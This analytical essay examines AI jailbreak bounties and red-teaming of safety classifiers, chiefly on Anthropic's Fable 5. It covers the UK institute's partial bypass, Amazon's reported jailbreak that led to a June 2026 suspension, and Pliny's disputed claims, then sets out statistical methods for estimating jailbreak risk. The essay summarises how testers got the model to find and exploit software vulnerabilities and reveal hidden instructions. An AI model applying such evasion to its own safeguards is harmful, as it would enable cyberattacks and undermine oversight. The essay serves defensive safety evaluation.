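Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported only that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Readers could easily have assumed that all of this testing was on Fable 5. The 100,000 attempts on the stand-in model give an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 33,000 attempts. The 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 give a bound of one per 670, if each submission counts as one attempt, which is fifty times weaker.

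Anthropic also cautions that participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and that they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. Vetting and the short duration also kept the private contest small. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back and try again for up to 400 turns, got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short cybersecurity tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. Anthropic does not regard the 5 percent as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

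The UK institute attacked the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole task. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The institute called its results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the attacks took, because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

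An unnamed Anthropic partner tested the same launch version and got a very different result. Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading detection, whether or not they used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The results are compatible because the institute's testers adapted their attack to the classifier, while the partner used a fixed list of old jailbreaks, which measures resistance to people who copy existing attacks. The partner's result is therefore almost no evidence of how likely a skilled attacker is to get through.

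Other testers mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt a method it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards. It then spent about five days on a published automated attack method without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed, and ALICE could not get the model to complete any of the tasks provided. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, which roughly fits these results. But several days is a modest barrier to a criminal group with funding.

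### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

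As far as anyone outside the government can tell, a reported jailbreak was the immediate cause of the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specifics, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. On 30 June, Anthropic identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly went to Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with US officials. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason, since ITPro also notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that officials had clashed with its leaders.

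Anthropic confirmed part of the report but disputed its importance. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it accepts that the researchers got past the safeguards and that Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Its first statement had mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a safety margin, and none of the model's special abilities.

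Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July was therefore a stricter system than the one the bounties had tested.

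The Gray Swan contests had not ruled out a jailbreak of this kind. The public contest produced two narrow successes in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, 500 people who each spent ten hours probing Fable 5 in its first days would find about ten more, and nearly two even at the 95 percent lower bound. The government reacted strongly to a jailbreak that the published counts had made almost certain. How much this jailbreak mattered depends on what it unlocked, which bounty counts don't measure.

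The claims Pliny the Liberator made that same month, which Anthropic disputed, can't count as successes by the standards of any bounty, because no independent grader seems to have scored the answers against an unguarded model. His examples covered chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and he also posted what he described as the model's hidden instructions, which Anthropic did not confirm as authentic, according to VPNCentral. The universal jailbreak he claimed in July to be withholding can't count as a success either.

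Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. By September, writing about the successor model Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its draft severity scale considers how broad a jailbreak is, how much it adds to existing tools, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. A universal jailbreak that took great skill to use might not rank as critical, so the newer statement may be weaker.

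### Misleading bounties and narrow ones

The table compares each later finding with the bounty on the same or the nearest system.

| Later finding | Status | Same version? | Same standard? | Same access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' universal jailbreaks of the two-stage classifier | Reported by Anthropic | Yes | Probably | Unknown, but the experts used automated tools |
| UK institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 result in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 result in press reports | Unclear | No, cybersecurity instead of biology | No for GPT-5.6, where testers saw the classifiers' labels |
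| UK institute's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 | Institute's findings, published by Anthropic | Close | No, single answers and parts of longer tasks | Unclear |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Anthropic confirms the bypass and disputes its severity | Close | No, narrow | Unknown |
| Pliny's bypass of Fable 5 | Claim only, disputed by Anthropic | Close | No grading | No, ordinary public access |

Only the two-stage classifier comes close to a fair test of a bounty's prediction, and there the bounty's headline was misleading. Participants had five near misses and no complete success, but experts succeeded completely. The bounty measured what several thousand hours of mixed effort could do. Anthropic was right to publish the footnote, because without it readers could not have known how far that fell short of what experts could do.

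The Fable 5 bounties showed only that people without API access rarely completed whole offensive tasks, and nothing that happened in June contradicts that. The institute's single answers and Amazon's list of vulnerabilities would probably not have won either contest. The mistake was to treat the absence of universal jailbreaks as evidence that there were no narrow ones, or to count hours that participants had spent on another model as testing of Fable 5.

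OpenAI has not published the results of its biology bounties, so there is no public prediction from them to check. The institute's successes against GPT-5.6 are indirect evidence, because they show that a small expert team with inside information could repeatedly defeat closely related safeguards, under the same monitoring design, in less time than the average participant spent on Anthropic's 2024 bounty. If OpenAI announced that nobody had ever claimed its $50,000 prize, an analyst would have to weigh that against the fact that the best testers had not yet failed.

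## Using a bounty result in a risk assessment

Anthropic's invited bounty of 2024 ended with no universal jailbreak after about 4,720 hours of attacks. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to turn such a result into a forecast. For example, if it expects 50 people to attack the system for 40 hours each in the first year, it has to estimate the probability that at least one of them finds a universal jailbreak.

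### One conversion from start to finish

The analyst first has to choose what counts as one trial. Hours of work suit this question better than prompts or participants, though using them assumes that every hour is equally productive. Counting prompts would treat one person's thousands of related attempts as separate evidence, and counting participants would ignore the difference between the 40 hours expected of each attacker and the 26 that the average participant worked.

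After zero successes in 4,720 hours, the 95 percent upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,580 hours. The 50 attackers will put in 2,000 hours, so at that rate they would find 1.27 on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1.27) ≈ 72 percent.

With participants as the trial, the answer would have been 56 percent.

Participants also borrow methods from each other, so their failures are not independent evidence. A correlation of 0.02 between people raises the bound on the average participant's success rate from 1.6 to 3.9 percent. If the later attackers share methods in the same way, they will also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a year with no success more likely at any given average rate. The net effect of both changes is an increase in the 72 percent figure to 84 percent.

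Both figures are worst cases, because they use the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence. For a best estimate, the analyst has to average over all possible rates, which requires a prior.

| Treatment of the unknown rate | Chance of a universal jailbreak, people independent | Same, with a correlation of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent upper bound | 72 percent | 84 percent |
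| Uniform prior | 30 percent | 38 percent |
| Jeffreys prior | 16 percent | 21 percent |
| Log-uniform prior, from one in a million | 4 percent | 5 percent |

The log-uniform prior is the easiest of the three to defend, so the best single estimate is about 5 percent, provided that the attackers resemble the bounty participants and face the same system.

### What moves the answer most

The choice of prior changes the answer about sevenfold, but correlation matters little once the analyst has chosen one. The shape of the learning curve has a moderate effect. The 72 percent bound falls to 64 percent if people become less productive in proportion to the square root of the time worked, and rises to 86 percent if their chance of success per hour increases in proportion to the time worked. Ten times as many attackers would raise the log-uniform estimate from 4 to 21 percent.

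An analyst assessing the whole service would count the deployment fault as a success. This changes the answer more, raising the log-uniform estimate from 4 to 30 percent.

The estimate changes most when the analyst drops the assumption that attackers resemble bounty participants. If one of the 50 attackers is a team that needs 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, that team alone has a 33 percent chance of finding one in 40 hours, and the log-uniform estimate rises from 4 to about 36 percent. The published result can't exclude such a team, because nobody knows whether anyone that skilled took part. Analysts therefore have more reason to study who might attack than to refine the bound.

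### From a jailbreak to a finished project

Someone who gets answers out of a model still has to use them. In the step-by-step model of Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has to complete all N steps of a project, with a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each. Their full version also counts partial answers, which the attacker gets the other 40 percent of the time. A detailed answer gives a 95 percent chance of completing the step and a partial answer 50 percent. The chance of completing one step is therefore

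0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77 percent,

compared with 95 percent for someone using an unguarded model. The gap looks small, but it compounds. Over 50 steps the person with the unguarded model succeeds 7.7 percent of the time and the other about twice in a million. That is a reduction of about 36,000 times, and Sharma and colleagues' own simulations give a median of about 100,000.

Most of this reduction depends on the steps being independent, and they are not independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak. The table compares the original model with one in which one attacker in a hundred has a universal jailbreak and the others are unchanged.

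| Steps in the project | Reduction in success, steps independent | Reduction if 1 percent of attackers have a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 20 | 67 times | 40 times |
| 50 | 36,000 times | 100 times |

The reduction can't exceed one divided by the share of attackers who have a universal jailbreak, however long the project lasts. The 2024 bounty doesn't rule out a share as high as 1.6 percent, so at 95 percent confidence it supports a reduction of at most about 62 times. The larger figure comes from the model's assumptions.

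Retries weaken the result too. If an attacker notices failed steps and can try each step up to three times, with an independent 77 percent chance of success each time, the chance of completing all 50 steps is about 54 percent. With an unguarded model and the same retries it is over 99 percent, so the safeguards would reduce the attacker's chances by less than half. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions.

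They also argue that their inputs are pessimistic. This is partly fair, since the 60 percent figure comes from the best participant, who had feedback from the grader. But pessimistic estimates of each step don't make up for an optimistic assumption about how the steps are related. Sharma and colleagues say that their error bars don't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

### A probability, a bound or a cost

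Analysts can take three positions on what to conclude from a bounty with no successful jailbreaks. The most ambitious is that it supports a numerical failure probability, which the developer should publish. The best argument is that the developer has to either release the model or hold it back, and either choice implies a view of how likely failure is. If the developer publishes the number and the prior behind it, outsiders can check both, whereas they can do little with a statement that extensive testing found nothing. Clymer and colleagues make a similar case for their own risk model, which they expect to be highly uncertain but generally more helpful than no model.

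Kaur's calculations support this position where failures are fairly common. Halving the odds that a system fails 1 percent of the time rather than 0.5 percent takes 138 independent trials without a failure, fewer than the 183 participants in the 2024 bounty. Cutting those odds by a factor of ten takes 458. When the rates compared are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same reductions take 1,386 and 4,602 trials, far more than the participant numbers Anthropic has published for its bounties.

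Others would say that a bounty supplies only an upper bound, and that this bound is too loose to be useful for rare, severe harms. If a developer will accept one universal jailbreak a century from 50 attackers a year, each running one 40-hour campaign, then a campaign may succeed at most one time in 5,000. The 2024 result gives a bound of about one in 40, which is 125 times too high. A prior can close the gap, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. Kaur finds the same limit for fixed sets of prompts. If one system fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 and another fails half as often, even 100,000 independent trials without a failure could not halve the odds that the system tested is the worse one. For such harms, Kaur wants developers to declare that clean results can't certify safety at any feasible scale, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

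Kaur adds that zero failures on one kind of input place no limit on failures on another, such as attacks by well-funded teams that did not take part in the bounty, unless the analyst assumes some link between the two kinds.

The remaining position is that a bounty measures how much effort it takes to break the system. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, develop this most fully in an example safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their example, experts write a set of requests that represent a harmful project, and hired attackers try to get them answered. Each attacker's results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent evading the safeguards. The developer adds the time an attacker would have lost to account bans, then combines the curves and extends them.

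The next step converts hours into risk. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a novice who has spent time t succeeds with an unguarded model, and Q the number of requests the novice makes per day. If evading the safeguards for r requests takes extra time E(r), the chance of success with the guarded model, p_post, satisfies

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

With the safeguards in place, a novice needs more time to reach the same chance of success. The developer averages p_post over the distribution of how long people are willing to persist to get the chance that an average attempt succeeds, then multiplies this by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success.

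For example, a project might need 60 requests at one a day, and safeguards might add 40 days. If half of the people who start would persist for 60 days but only a fifth for 100, the safeguards cut the number of successes by 60 percent. This calculation doesn't require assuming that the classifier is unbreakable, but it depends on how long dangerous people would persist, which threat experts have to guess.

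A bounty with no successes can enter this model only as a set of curves that stay at zero. The model covers attempts that last more than two weeks, which leaves time for much more evasion than the 26 hours the average participant spent in 2024. The developer would have to extend the curves well past the point where testing stopped, and a flat line at zero doesn't show where they start to rise.

When its searches found no jailbreak, FAR.AI reported a minimum cost of finding one. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models, using publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

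This is easier to grasp than a failure probability, but it has the same weaknesses. If the search cost $14,200, the 95 percent lower bound on the average cost per find is only about $4,700, because a search that averages $4,700 per find would find nothing 5 percent of the time on a $14,200 budget. The novice that Clymer and colleagues consider has up to $30,000, enough for either sum. The figure also covers only one search method. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and the UK institute's testers had found several before release.

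The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework also grades effort, scoring "ease of discovery" from zero to three, Tom's Hardware reports. A jailbreak scores zero if finding it takes very heavy spending on model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up. But the framework rates successful jailbreaks in cybersecurity, according to Kumari in *Explained*. It therefore can't be used to score a bounty that nobody won. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

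Ease of discovery can also mean how easily an attacker could obtain the method today, rather than how hard it was to find. In Anthropic's earlier draft scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A method found in one afternoon could therefore score zero until somebody leaked it, and would then get the maximum score.

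Effort is the best of the three to publish, because hours and dollars involve the fewest assumptions about unknown attackers. A release decision still requires a probability, which analysts can derive from the effort figures using their own priors. Advocates of the bound are right that no realistic bounty can provide enough evidence by itself when the potential harm is catastrophic.

### When the evidence expires

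All these calculations assume that attackers face the system that participants tested. Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be a conservative proxy for the deployed ones, meaning that the tested system should be no harder to break. The 2024 test did not meet this requirement, because the prototype was much stricter than the versions Anthropic built afterwards.

They want the tested system to differ little from the deployed one, and in their example the two differ only in how often the developer patches them. The developer patches the deployed system every 24 hours. In testing, it also patches whenever an attacker has had three requests answered. Without the extra patching, a tester with a working jailbreak could get every request on the list answered at once, while a real novice could use only about three answers a day and would face a patched system the next morning.

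An old bounty result is still evidence, but the analyst has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the analyst halves the weight of the 4,720 hours for each major change to the classifier, its threshold or the model behind it. After three changes, the hours count as 590, and the log-uniform estimate for the 50 attackers rises from 4 percent to about 14 percent. Halving is arbitrary, but it is easier to defend than giving the old hours full weight.

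Evidence can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change, because somebody may publish a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue throughout deployment, with testers who search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a real attacker might. Under their proposal, the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of seeing risk rise towards its limit. When they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because a harmful project takes time. They leave open what to do about harms that need only a few days.

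The severity of a jailbreak can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw back then would have been rated severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner detects the flaw. The harm from each classifier failure can therefore shrink or grow while the failure probability stays constant.

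### Bounties that would supply better evidence

A bounty with no successes could mean that the classifier is strong or that the attackers were weak. Testing a deliberately weakened system, which Kaur calls a positive control, can help tell which. A developer could randomly assign 100 participants, without telling them, to the real classifier or to a copy with a looser threshold. If ten of the 50 people on the weakened copy succeeded and none of the 50 on the real one did, a split that lopsided would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of occurring if the two systems were equally strong. If nobody succeeded on either, the developer would know that the bounty was almost no evidence of a strong classifier. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against them.

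FAR.AI's comparison works as an accidental positive control. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the organisation ran the same attacks under the same conditions on all four models. The attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the failure to find any on the other two models is good evidence that they resist public techniques much better. It doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak, because a control needs a weakness about as hard to find as the one the developer is worried about, and the weaknesses in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far easier to find. Testing several weakened copies of the classifier, each stricter than the last, would show how quickly attackers' success falls as the classifier approaches its deployed setting.

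Measuring how often the same testers "break" an acceptably safe system is harder, because nobody has a system known to be safe. According to Kaur, an upper limit on that rate would be enough for a cautious estimate.

Planted weaknesses work in a similar way but on a single system. The developer builds, for example, ten flaws into a test copy and counts how many the participants find. If they find eight, they would miss an unplanned flaw of similar difficulty about 20 percent of the time. An analyst who initially put the probability of such a flaw at 50 percent would lower it to 17 percent if the bounty turned up no unplanned flaws. But ten flaws give only a rough estimate. The true catch rate could be as low as 49 percent, in which case the probability would fall only to 34 percent. A larger problem is that developers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and participants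 may be best at finding those kinds. The developer also has to be certain that none of the planted flaws reaches customers.

If two teams search for jailbreaks independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 jailbreaks that get a target question answered, another finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, so its ten are probably about half of the total, which suggests 20 in all. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still missing. The estimate tends to be too low because both teams find the easy jailbreaks first. It is also unreliable if the teams share information, so Anthropic's ban on participants discussing their work would help.

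When a bounty pays only for new methods, the developer loses information about how often participants find the same one. Paying a smaller amount for duplicate reports would preserve that information. If nobody wins the bounty, the developer would have to look for overlap among partial successes.

Stopping rules matter because a developer can always obtain a clean result by waiting for one. A classifier with a true rate of one universal jailbreak per 500 hours has a 5 percent chance of going 1,500 hours without a find. If the developer patches after every find, restarts the clock, and stops at the first clean 1,500 hours, it will get a clean run after about 9,500 hours on average, even if the patches make no difference. Readers who saw only the last 1,500 hours would conclude that the rate was probably lower than it is. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the failure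 rates they aim to detect, their sampling strategy and their decision criteria before the test. For a bounty, the plan should also fix the number of hours or campaigns and commit the developer to publishing every find, including those it has already patched.

Clymer and colleagues also suggest that testers should not own shares in the developer, since a failed attack makes release more likely, and that they should receive enough money and information to match a real attacker. The most cautious version of the test gives testers the correct answers in advance, so that they know where the model has gone wrong. If these testers found no jailbreak, that would be stronger evidence than if they had to guess where the errors were. The rules would have to forbid them from pasting in an answer and getting the model to repeat it.

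One proposed way to learn more from a rare success is for the developer to make several variations of the jailbreak and give them to different testers. This provides many tests of how well patching works, but no more evidence about how often people find jailbreaks in the first place.

Finally, developers could report what they already know. Kaur's template lists the quantities a reader needs to weigh a clean result, and the table gives the main ones for the 2024 bounty.

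| Item in Kaur's template | Anthropic's invited bounty, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Adaptive attacks by people |
| Trial unit and number | Campaign, at most 183 |
| Successes | 0, or 1 with the deployment fault |
| Exact 95 percent upper bound | 1.6 percent, or 2.6 with the fault |
| Correlation between trials | Not published |
| Success rate against a known weak system | Not published |
| Success rate against an acceptable system | Not published |
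| Likelihood ratio of the clean result | Impossible to calculate without the two rates above |

Kaur expects most of this to need no new measurement, which is true of the counts but less true of the success rates against weak and acceptable systems. The template mainly covers fixed sets of prompts, so a bounty also needs entries for the distribution of hours per participant, the prizes, and the refusal rates of both the tested and the deployed version. Outsiders know how little the 2024 result can show about a classifier that customers would tolerate only because Sharma and colleagues published the prototype's 44 percent refusal rate.
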